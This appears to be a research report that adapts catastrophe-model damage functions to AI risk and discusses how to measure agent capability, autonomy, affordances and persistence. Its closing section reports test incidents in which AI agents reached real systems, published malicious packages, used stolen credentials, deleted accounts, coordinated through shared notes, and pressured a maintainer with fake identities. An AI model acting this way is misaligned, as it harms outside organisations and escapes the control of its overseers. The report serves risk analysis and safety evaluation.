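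| Type of damage | Cases | Correlation with depth | Correlation with velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural damage to homes | 339 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Structural damage to roads | 134 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Repair cost of homes, from interviews | 256 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Repair cost of homes, from aid records | 1,273 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Days a business was partly disrupted | up to 126 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

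Velocity was useful only for predicting damage to roads, where it did better than depth. Its other statistically significant correlations were very weak. Repair costs from interviews had a correlation of 0.15 with the lowest velocity around each home and 0.13 with the highest (the table uses average velocities). Even for roads, velocity left most of the variation unexplained, and adding depth did not improve the prediction. Neither variable predicted what the city spent on road repairs, and an extra intensity variable doesn't help if something else determines the loss. For almost half the damaged sections, the repairs cost at least as much as a full replacement, because cities tend to modernise a road when they rebuild it.

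Kreibich and colleagues advise against general use of velocity in models of monetary loss, and their data supports that for floods like this one. It is weaker evidence about fast floods, because an effect that appears only in fast water would be hard to find in this sample. Most of the damaged properties were in water moving at less than half a metre per second. Even at one metre per second, the water's movement adds only as much energy as about five extra centimetres of depth, compared with 1.3 metres of depth at five metres per second. Kreibich and colleagues also suspect that most of the simulations underestimated the highest speeds, because the simulations did not represent streets and houses separately.

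In July 2021, a flash flood swept through the steep, narrow Ahr valley in western Germany. Pažourková, Salaj and Wong Montoya (2022), in *Incorporation of Flow Velocity in Flood Damage Estimation*, simulated the flood in two badly hit towns, Schuld and Altenahr, using a catastrophe model with a single measure that combines depth and velocity. Compared with the usual model based on depth, the estimated monetary loss was only slightly higher, but the pattern of damage matched the pattern observed in satellite images significantly better. Pažourková et al. expect velocity to be most useful on steep ground and after short, extreme rain.

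*Field survey assessment of flood loads and related building damage*, by Wüthrich, Korswagen and colleagues, similarly found that building failures in the valley were closely connected with local depth and velocity, and with the building's position. This agrees with the hurricane study by Massarra and colleagues, in which water speed helped predict the complete failure of homes near the coast.

Data on fast water remain scarce. The German engineers Maiwald and Schwarz, who also worked on the 2009 study, had about 1,200 damage records from Saxony with flow velocities, but none above 2.5 metres per second. They added more than 238,000 cases from the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Those records included water depth but not velocity, so the engineers estimated velocity from depth using an average ratio between the two. The added cases cover higher velocities, but they cannot separate the effect of velocity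 from that of depth, because one was calculated from the other.

### Depth against several variables in Italy

In January 2014 the River Secchia broke through a levee near Modena in northern Italy and flooded about 52 square kilometres. *Development and assessment of uni- and multivariable flood loss models for Emilia-Romagna* (Carisi, Schröter and colleagues, 2018) used 1,330 owners' damage claims to compare single-variable damage functions with a random forest that used several variables. Besides depth, the data included water velocity, flood duration, and each building's area, value and type of structure. As in the hurricane study, some of the added variables describe the building rather than the flood.

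The models predicted damage as a share of each building's value. On the buildings used to fit it, the random forest had a root-mean-square error of 6.2 percentage points, half the 12.5 points of a curve based on depth. When both models were fitted to two-thirds of the records and tested on the remaining third, the forest's error rose to 12.0 points and the depth curve's stayed at 12.5, so the gain fell from 50% to 4%. The forest kept more of its lead in average absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, with 7.8 points against 8.9.

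Lazzarin, Viero and colleagues (2022), in *A new framework for flood damage assessment*, describe the literature as "unambiguous" in showing that models with several variables outperform those that use depth alone, and cite the Italian study as part of the evidence. The test on unseen buildings supports a weaker conclusion, that the extra variables helped a little in an unusually well-documented flood.

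The extra variables did not improve the estimate of total damage, either. Owners in the district had claimed 15.2 million euros of damage to buildings. With the full data, the forest underestimated this by 9.2% and the depth curve overestimated it by 2.6%. An insurer interested in one building would still prefer the forest, which had smaller errors for individual buildings. The depth curve estimated the total more accurately because its larger errors mostly cancelled.

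The source of the damage function mattered far more than the number of variables. Carisi and colleagues also tried ten depth-damage curves from other sources. A German curve did as well as their own, with an error of 12.5 points and a total within 2.1% of the claims. A widely used British curve overestimated the total by 342%, and a European Commission curve for the United Kingdom overestimated it by 570%. The Commission's curve for countries without their own data, the one meant for Italy, overestimated it by about 250%. A modeller with a limited budget would have gained much more from a few hundred local records of depth and damage than from adding a second variable to a borrowed function.

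### Why depth remains the usual choice

A flood's depth is easy to measure, even weeks later, because the water leaves a line on the wall, but it leaves no comparable mark of its speed. Carisi and colleagues checked their simulated depths at about 50 places and found them within 20 centimetres of the observed depths. Velocity has to come from the simulation, and the result depends heavily on how detailed the map is. In the 2009 study, the simulation that represented individual streets and buildings gave much higher maximum speeds than simulations that used 25-metre grid squares.

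Depth is also directly linked to repair costs in a slow flood. The owner has to replace soaked plaster, floors and wiring whether or not the water was moving, and deeper water reaches more of them. Kreibich and colleagues note that the usual focus on depth is based on treating slowly rising river floods as the typical case. Across 2,499 damage points in their data, depth and velocity had a rank correlation of 0.46, so depth already includes some of the information in velocity.

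A depth curve has few numbers to estimate, and it lost no accuracy when Carisi and colleagues fitted it to fewer records. They conclude that functions of one variable are still a good compromise when data is limited and uncertain.

The same habit has kept duration out of most flood models. Lazzarin and colleagues object that these models use only the worst conditions of an event, such as its maximum depth, and ignore how the damage builds up. In their alternative, which resembles AIR's treatment of wind, damage grows at a rate that depends on the current state of the water and slows as it approaches the maximum that water in that state can cause. They demonstrated the method on invented floods affecting crops, buildings and people, but did not test it against recorded losses. It needs more parameters, and it is not yet known whether it predicts damage better than maximum depth does.

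### Separate damage functions for wind and surge

A modeller can build one damage surface for both hurricane wind and storm surge or give each peril its own damage function. Modellers often choose separate functions because wind and surge damage different parts of a building. Wind strips the roof and breaks windows, letting in rain that ruins ceilings and furniture. Surge soaks the lowest floor first, can wash out the soil under the foundations, and in bad cases knocks down the walls.

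Raising a house on stilts also keeps it above the surge but does not shelter it from wind, which stronger roof connections help it withstand. Separate functions let the modeller use floor height for surge damage and roof type for wind damage. They need fewer estimates too, since three wind speeds and three water depths require six estimates in separate functions and nine in a surface. Insurers also have to know how much of the loss each hazard caused, because standard US home policies cover wind but exclude flood.

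Modelling wind and surge damage separately is inaccurate when both perils damage the same thing. If wind alone would destroy 30% of a house's value and surge alone 50%, the total is 80% only if they damage different parts. If rain through a broken window has already ruined the ground-floor carpets and cupboards, the model should not count their loss again when the surge arrives. The modeller needs a rule for this overlap, and claims data is little help in choosing one because it often omits which peril caused which damage.

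Separate models can also hide how often wind and surge losses occur together. JBA Risk Management's *Flood and hurricane modelling in unison*, from a firm that sells flood models, warns that modelling the perils in isolation can understate extreme losses when they are correlated. Suppose an insurer has a 10% chance each year of losing 100 million dollars to wind and the same chance of losing that amount to surge. The expected loss is 20 million dollars a year however the two are related, but a 200 million dollar loss occurs on average once in a hundred years if they are independent and once in ten if they always occur together. Separate damage functions can still give a correct answer, but only if the hazard part of the model supplies the joint distribution of wind and surge.

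### When a second variable paid off

In the successful cases, the second variable captured a kind of damage that the first missed. Prolonged wind wears out fasteners that a short gust of the same speed would leave intact, and fast water tears up roads that still water only covers. In the slow floods, velocity did little to improve predictions of repair costs, which came mostly from wetting. The choice of which loss to predict mattered as much as the choice of variable, since velocity helped predict the condition of a road but not the cost of repairing it.

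The extra variable also had to differ a lot between events that were similar on the first variable. Hurricanes Emily and Wilma had nearly the same wind speed but very different durations. Water in the Ahr valley moved fast enough for velocity to matter, whereas most of the German properties in the 2002 study stood in slow water. Finding no effect in ordinary events is therefore poor evidence about the extreme events that catastrophe models are built to estimate. Similarly, we would learn little about the effects of persistence or autonomy from a year in which nearly all AI agents ran short tasks under close supervision.

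Modellers gained less from an extra variable when they could not measure it well at each building or had too few records to estimate its effect. Duration avoided much of this problem in AIR's model because the simulated storm already included wind speed over time, and the model needed no new damage function. Persistence might be just as easy to add to an AI hazard model if an agent's hourly risk of causing harm were known and stayed roughly constant. An agent that accumulates passwords or unfinished plans would be more like a house with a broken window, because what happened in earlier hours would change the risk in later ones.

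## How capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence can be measured

Analysts measure an AI system's capability by giving it tasks and scoring the results. To measure its autonomy, affordances and persistence, they mostly have to find out how someone has set it up. The result may be a number of hours, a percentage or a label such as "level 4", and its type limits which calculations analysts can do with it.

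Wind speed is measured in units from zero, so one wind can be twice as fast as another, whereas a ranking such as weak, medium and strong only puts cases in order. The one-variable loss formula works with either, because it only multiplies each level's rate by that level's probability and adds the results. If the modeller of the wooden house renamed the 85, 110 and 145 mph winds "weak", "medium" and "strong", the total would still be 0.0065 losses a year. The modeller does need numbers to estimate the damage at 125 mph from the figures for 110 and 145, or to extend the curve to a storm stronger than any on record. Extending the curve matters more for AI than for wind, since developers keep releasing models stronger than any in the existing data.

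### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes. Scores rank models but do not measure how much more capable one is than another, because they depend on how hard the tasks are. Moving from 40% to 50% may take a larger or smaller improvement than moving from 80% to 90%, and a model that completes every task scores 100% no matter how far its ability exceeds what the tasks require.

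Item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into one index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index is hard to interpret because it has no unit outside the tests. A high score may also not carry over to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

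### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

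$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$. A better agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon would be 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long.

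Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) published the first measurements in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the 50-minute one. METR needed the new tasks because it considered results above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable. After METR enlarged the old set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times.

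Equal steps in hours need not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the equation with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, which shows how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A damage function that treats every doubling as an equal step would be wrong in the flat stretch. Current models are well beyond that stretch, but the evidence for a straight line is weakest where modellers would want to extend it, because few of the longest tasks had measured human times.

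Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of AI progress mostly depend on the trend, which is robust, but a damage function depends on each model's horizon, which is much less certain.

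A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Models also remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A risk model therefore needs a horizon for the skills that each pathway requires, since a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to how well a model could commit telephone fraud.

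Developers can also raise a model's time horizon by training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and that most candidates for those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises with published descriptions.

The 50% success rate used for time horizons is a choice, and harm may call for a different one. An attacker who can try 20 times needs only one success. If each try independently had a 10% chance, the attacker would succeed at least once 88% of the time, which is a reason to use the 10% horizon. Retries help less than this calculation implies, because tries on the same task are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with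 the mixed tasks. METR also warns that its equation has too few parameters to fit the ends of the curve separately, so a 10% or 20% horizon would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### What a time horizon already includes

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours. The horizon also depends on more than the model, because METR has to choose a value for each of the other three variables to run the test.

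Nobody helps the agent during METR's tasks, so its autonomy is at the maximum. METR determines its affordances by supplying tools through a scaffold, the software around the model. Limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process cap its persistence in each run. The result is capability at one setting of these three variables, so the sample in the omitted-variable formula contains only one value of each. METR uses trial runs to choose among several scaffolds for each model, and it has studied how the choice affects the measured horizon.

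METR's time horizon is a measure of capability, but it also reflects much of a model's autonomy. An agent that makes a mistake in the third hour of a task has to notice and fix it alone, so a long horizon shows that the model can work without supervision. No person answers questions or corrects the agent during METR's tasks, so the horizon doesn't measure how much better the agent would do with supervision or how much harm a supervisor would catch.

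METR's time horizon overlaps less with persistence. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could split them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A long horizon therefore shows that a model can keep track of a long piece of work, but not how long a company will leave it running. An agent with a one-hour horizon can work through a queue of small jobs for months.

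### Autonomy: what a system could sustain and what it is granted

Autonomy is usually scored by assigning a system to one of several ordered levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
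| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over its tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and resolves blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off |

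Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. They show how the same model, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of AI, could work at any of their five levels. At level 3 the agent asks which literature the user cares about, while at level 4 it chooses the literature itself and stops only when it needs something like a password.

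Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale of autonomy. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal (the person or people in charge) dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself while the principal directly oversees all the others, and at A.2 it can do a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions, at A.4 it needs no help in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it can do everything without oversight. These levels combine what the system can do with what people allow it to do. If a company approves every step a very capable agent takes, the agent ranks at A.5 by ability but near the bottom by permission.

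Both scales are rankings. Nothing shows that moving from level 2 to level 3 adds as much risk as moving from level 4 to level 5, so averaging levels is meaningless. This is less of a problem than it would be for capability, because each scale has a highest level and a modeller can estimate a separate probability of harm for each level without extrapolating.

Deciding which level of autonomy a system has is harder. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts benchmark tasks alone and is at level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help until it passes, and the amount of help sets the level. The level therefore depends partly on capability, since an agent working on tasks well within its time horizon would usually pass a modest threshold alone. It also depends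 on the test. The same agent could be at level 5 with a threshold of 60% and at level 3 with a threshold of 95%, and easier tasks would also raise its level. The procedure measures how much autonomy a system could sustain, even if its owner insists on approving every action.

The autonomy that people grant AI systems can be measured from records of real use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Among the longest-running sessions, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic infers that models were already capable of more autonomy than their users gave them.

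Anthropic also contrasts a figure of about 42 minutes, which only one in a thousand stretches of work exceeded, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The 42 minutes are the agent's own working time, while the five hours are the time a person would need, so the actual gap is smaller. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it one hour. The typical stretch was much shorter than 42 minutes, though, so most users were still far from the limit.

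Autonomy could also be measured by counting human interventions per session, which gives a quantity rather than a level. Among Anthropic staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The average could have fallen because the agent needed less correction or because people paid less attention, and the count alone doesn't show which. Experienced users auto-approved actions more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to monitoring the work as a whole, a role between Feng's approver and observer.

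The levels have two other weaknesses. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent at level 4 may have no person approving anything. They also worry that an inattentive approver may accept every request. Such an approver provides no effective control, and in a risk model autonomy has to mean freedom from effective human control.

### Affordances: inventories, severity classes and hazard lists

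An agent's affordances are the tools it can call, the accounts it can use and the networks it can reach, and a company can list them by reading the agent's configuration. The simplest score is the number of tools, but this is a poor measure of danger because one tool that runs any command on a server can do more than forty tools that each look up a different record.

Sorting the tools by the worst action they permit works better. An analyst could class them as reading data, making reversible changes, or making irreversible changes, and separately rank their network reach from none to the open internet. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot modify it directly, but harm may still follow if people rely on the agent's output or if that output feeds a system with broader permissions. The inventory therefore has to track where the agent's output goes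 as well as what the agent itself can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" scale is the most developed ranking. They rate an agent's impact on its environment as observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and its environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. They assign each combination a level from E.0 to E.5. An agent that can only observe is at E.0 in any environment. An agent with constrained impact in a simulated environment is at E.1, and the level rises by one for each step up in impact and each step from simulated to mediated to physical.

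The coding agent with the password to the live billing database fits none of the environment types in this table. Its environment is not simulated, since the customers are real, not mediated, since no person stands between the agent and the records, and not physical, since the agent touches no objects. The table also puts three different systems at level E.3, including one with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as initial guidance and suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of actions.

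Empowerment is a true quantity that measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it will observe later. In a predictable environment, it depends on the number of distinguishable states the agent can bring about. It doesn't account for how much people care about those states, so deleting the billing database and changing the colour of a button each add one state to the total.

The Tool Dexterity Index, described in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), measures how skillfully an agent uses its tools, so it belongs under capability rather than affordances. It awards 1 point when an agent makes the best use of a tool, deducts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that has only a calculator can score a perfect 1, while an agent that has full control of a server but uses its tools badly can score close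 to zero.

Capability also makes the inventory unreliable. A more capable agent is more likely to find access its owner did not intend, such as a password in a forgotten file, so the inventory is only a lower bound on what the agent can reach.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses affordances to find hazards, without rating the affordances on a scale. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries for estimating how often chains of failures end in disaster. For AI, assessors look for hazards by working through aspects of a system, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, then estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. For the billing agent, they would start from the database password and ask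 what could happen to the payment records and how likely that is.

With this approach, assessors don't have to decide whether a database password is worse than an email account. They use each affordance only to identify possible harms, then describe those harms with numbers. But the method provides no scale on which to place the next system, so a new set of tools requires a new assessment. A damage surface would supply the estimate for any combination it covers.

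### Persistence: run length, memory and leftovers

Persistence has the most natural units of the three deployment variables because it can be measured in hours and days. But it is hard to reduce to one number because a system can persist in several ways. Sienicki and Sienicki define persistence as the duration and continuity of a process, and include memory, scheduled execution and continuing services.

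Suppose one agent runs for 30 hours without a break, and then the company erases everything it stored. Another runs for five minutes every night for a year and reads its own notes each time. Both run for about 30 hours, but the second has a year to accumulate information and act on it. Running time matters for a hazard that grows by the hour, as in AIR's treatment of wind. The age of the oldest information the agent can still use matters more for a hazard that builds up across sessions.

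Published figures on run length, such as the 45 minutes for Claude Code, measure how long an agent works before it stops. Frequent user interruptions shorten runs, so these figures reflect autonomy as much as persistence. They also don't measure continuity, because an agent can stop ten times a day and resume the same project each time.

Memory across sessions needs two measurements, which are easy to confuse. The first is how much the deployment stores and for how long, which the company can read from its settings. The second is how well the model uses what is stored. Lassiter and Bent's "temporal coherence", a system's consistency across memory, context and intent, is of the second kind, so a model could be excellent at it and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

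Persistence after a task ends has no standard measure, but a company could list the scheduled jobs, background processes and valid credentials that remain an hour after an agent has finished, and note when each will expire. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* mentions several features of coding tools that would appear on such a list, including background sessions and schedules. Checking only the agent would miss some cases. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation's dependence on a process can keep it going even when no copy of the model runs continuously.

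How long a system persists is also different from how long its damage lasts. An agent that erases the backups with a five-second command causes lasting damage even though it hardly persisted. That damage belongs in the damage function, and including its duration in the intensity measure as well would count it twice.

### Comparing the lists of variables

Several of these authors propose complete lists. The table places each item beside the variable it most resembles, although the matches are approximate.

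| List | Capability | Autonomy | Affordances | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Capability, strategic competence | Autonomy | Access | Persistence |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | |
| Lassiter and Bent | Goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation | Autonomy | Environmental interaction | Temporal coherence |
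| Wisakanto and colleagues | Capabilities, domain knowledge | | Affordances | |

The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Lassiter and Bent want to settle what counts as an AI agent, so they include traits, such as learning, that make a system more like an agent without necessarily making it more dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match rules to kinds of agent. Sienicki and Sienicki's purpose is closest to that of a hazard model, since they ask which properties could make an AI system cause a catastrophe. However, they give no calibrated scale for any of their five variables.

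Their extra variable, strategic competence, is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond and to adapt when a plan fails. They concede that it overlaps with task capability, but a time horizon would largely fail to measure it because METR's tasks are self-contained and nobody in them is trying to stop the agent. It is worth measuring separately on pathways where defenders fight back, such as a cyber-attack on a company that is watching its network, but it hardly matters for an accidental deletion.

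Other items overlap, so a single improvement in a model can raise several scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make efficacy depend on the agent's capabilities as well as its environment, so a better model can score higher even if its permissions don't change. They also suggest gauging goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can perform compared with human effort, which is the same measure as METR's time horizon. A model with a longer time horizon would therefore score higher on goal complexity, probably on efficacy, and also on autonomy if the assessor reads "can perform all tasks" as a statement about ability.

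Osmani's levels combine autonomy with persistence. At the high end of the scale for orchestration, a system works continuously from a backlog or a schedule, which is persistence, and people step in only when something fails, which is autonomy. A company can have either without the other, as with an agent that runs all year but needs approval for every change.

Sorting the measurements by who controls them removes most of the double counting. The developer of a model largely determines its time horizon, skill with tools, coherence over long tasks and the autonomy it could sustain. The company that deploys the model decides which tools it has, which actions need approval, how long it runs and what it remembers. Feng and colleagues similarly separate autonomy from "agency", which in their usage is lower when an agent has few tools. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that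 can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision.

Under this division, capability describes the model, and the other three variables describe the deployment. Some measurements depend on both, because the scaffold that a company builds around a model affects what the model can do. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed.

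### Scoring the coding agent

Suppose the software company runs two agents on the same model. One works on a copy of the billing code in a sealed test environment. The other works on the live service and has the password to the customer database. All the settings in the table are invented.

| Variable | Test environment | Live service | Type of scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: 50% time horizon on software tasks | 12 hours | 12 hours | Quantity, uncertain by a factor of about 2 |
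| Autonomy granted: Feng's levels | 5, nobody reviews its steps | 4, an engineer approves each release | Ranking |
| Affordances: worst permitted action | Changes that can be undone, no network | Permanent changes, company network | Ranking |
| Persistence: running time and memory | 3 hours, then erased | 3 hours a night, notes kept for a year | Quantities |

The live agent scores lower on autonomy, higher on affordances and persistence, and the same on capability, so ranking the two requires a rule for weighing the variables against each other. The 12-hour figure is also doubtful for this company, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

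The live agent's autonomy score is also wrong in an important respect. The engineer approves each release of new code, but the agent can use the database password to change customers' records without releasing anything, so it is at level 4 for code and level 5 for the database. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, one assessor might choose A.3 because a person makes the critical decisions about releases, and another might choose A.5 because nobody oversees the changes to the records.

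The remedy is to score autonomy separately for each class of action in the affordance inventory. The company would record that the agent can read the code freely, release it only with approval, and delete customer records without approval. If the company then required approval for deletions, the database entry would drop to level 4, even though the agent's model, password and nightly schedule had not changed.

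## Evidence that the variables act together

The live billing agent now has a score on each of the four variables, but the scores don't show how harm depends on them. Capability may matter so much that the other three add little to harm at any given capability level. The variables may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. For example, an open internet connection could be almost harmless with a weak agent and dangerous with a strong one.

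A tester can check whether capability alone predicts the result by keeping the same model and changing one setting, such as how long it runs. If the result changes, capability alone cannot predict it. To detect an interaction, the tester has to make the same change to at least two models that differ in capability and see whether it matters more for one of them. Real incidents rarely allow either comparison because each happens under one combination of settings, but they do show which settings the people in charge had got wrong.

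### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026 two AI developers and a government institute reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. No person approved the agents' actions. In most of the tests, the agent's task was to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers had removed some of the safeguards that block hacking in released products, which is normal when measuring what a model can do.

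In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents involving four Claude models and seven runs. Each prompt told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

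The testers had been wrong about affordances, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened without the internet connection. But access alone was not enough. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access and found six of the seven runs there, a rate of less than one in 20,000. Many of the other runs may have had no working connection, so the rate among connected runs could be much higher.

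Running time also played a part. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions in its exercise before it came across the real company, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have ended that run first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up its task, but a fault in the test software kept it going, and it broke into outside systems before it used up its token budget. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a token budget caps how many it can use in a run.)

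OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger incident, in which agents under test got past their isolation controls in July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testers had assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another. Contact between agents extended their persistence as well as their affordances, because agents left notes in shared storage for others to read. What one run had learned therefore remained available after it ended, and a limit on each run no longer limited the whole effort.

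OpenAI traces most of the activity to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning on tasks they could not solve. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared notes, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The Claude agents had their extra access by mistake, but these agents obtained theirs themselves, so their capability widened their affordances.

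The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

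| Tests | What the testers assumed | What happened | Variable they had wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No internet access | The connection was open | Affordances |
| OpenAI | No internet access and no contact between agents | Agents obtained both | Affordances and persistence |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet to fetch tools | Some used it against real people | Propensity |

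These accounts are anecdotal evidence of how harm depends on the variables. They suggest that an open connection becomes more dangerous as models improve, which would be an interaction, but the newer models were also trained differently. The accounts can't show the effect of autonomy, because all the agents worked unsupervised.

### Longer runs with the same model

The best-controlled evidence concerns running time, because a tester can raise an agent's token budget and keep everything else the same. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) did this on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

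In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use these results to propose common risk limits for AI companies. They report that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Using a better model had an effect of similar size. At 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, completed 16 (45% more).

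Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts at 100 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 completed them in none. This difference could easily be chance, but Anterola and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model took over the network with a budget below 30 million tokens. Opus 4.6 failed even with a long run, and Mythos Preview failed with a short one, so success required both a strong model and a long run. This is an interaction between capability and persistence.

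AISI found a similar pattern on a broader set of hacking tasks. It gave each model a range of token budgets and estimated its time horizon at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a gain of about 3 hours 20 minutes. The same increase lengthened the horizon of the current best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, a gain of about 12 hours.

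As multiples, the two gains are much closer, at six and seven times, so the interaction looks large in hours but small in ratios. Some interaction remains, because the upward trend in horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

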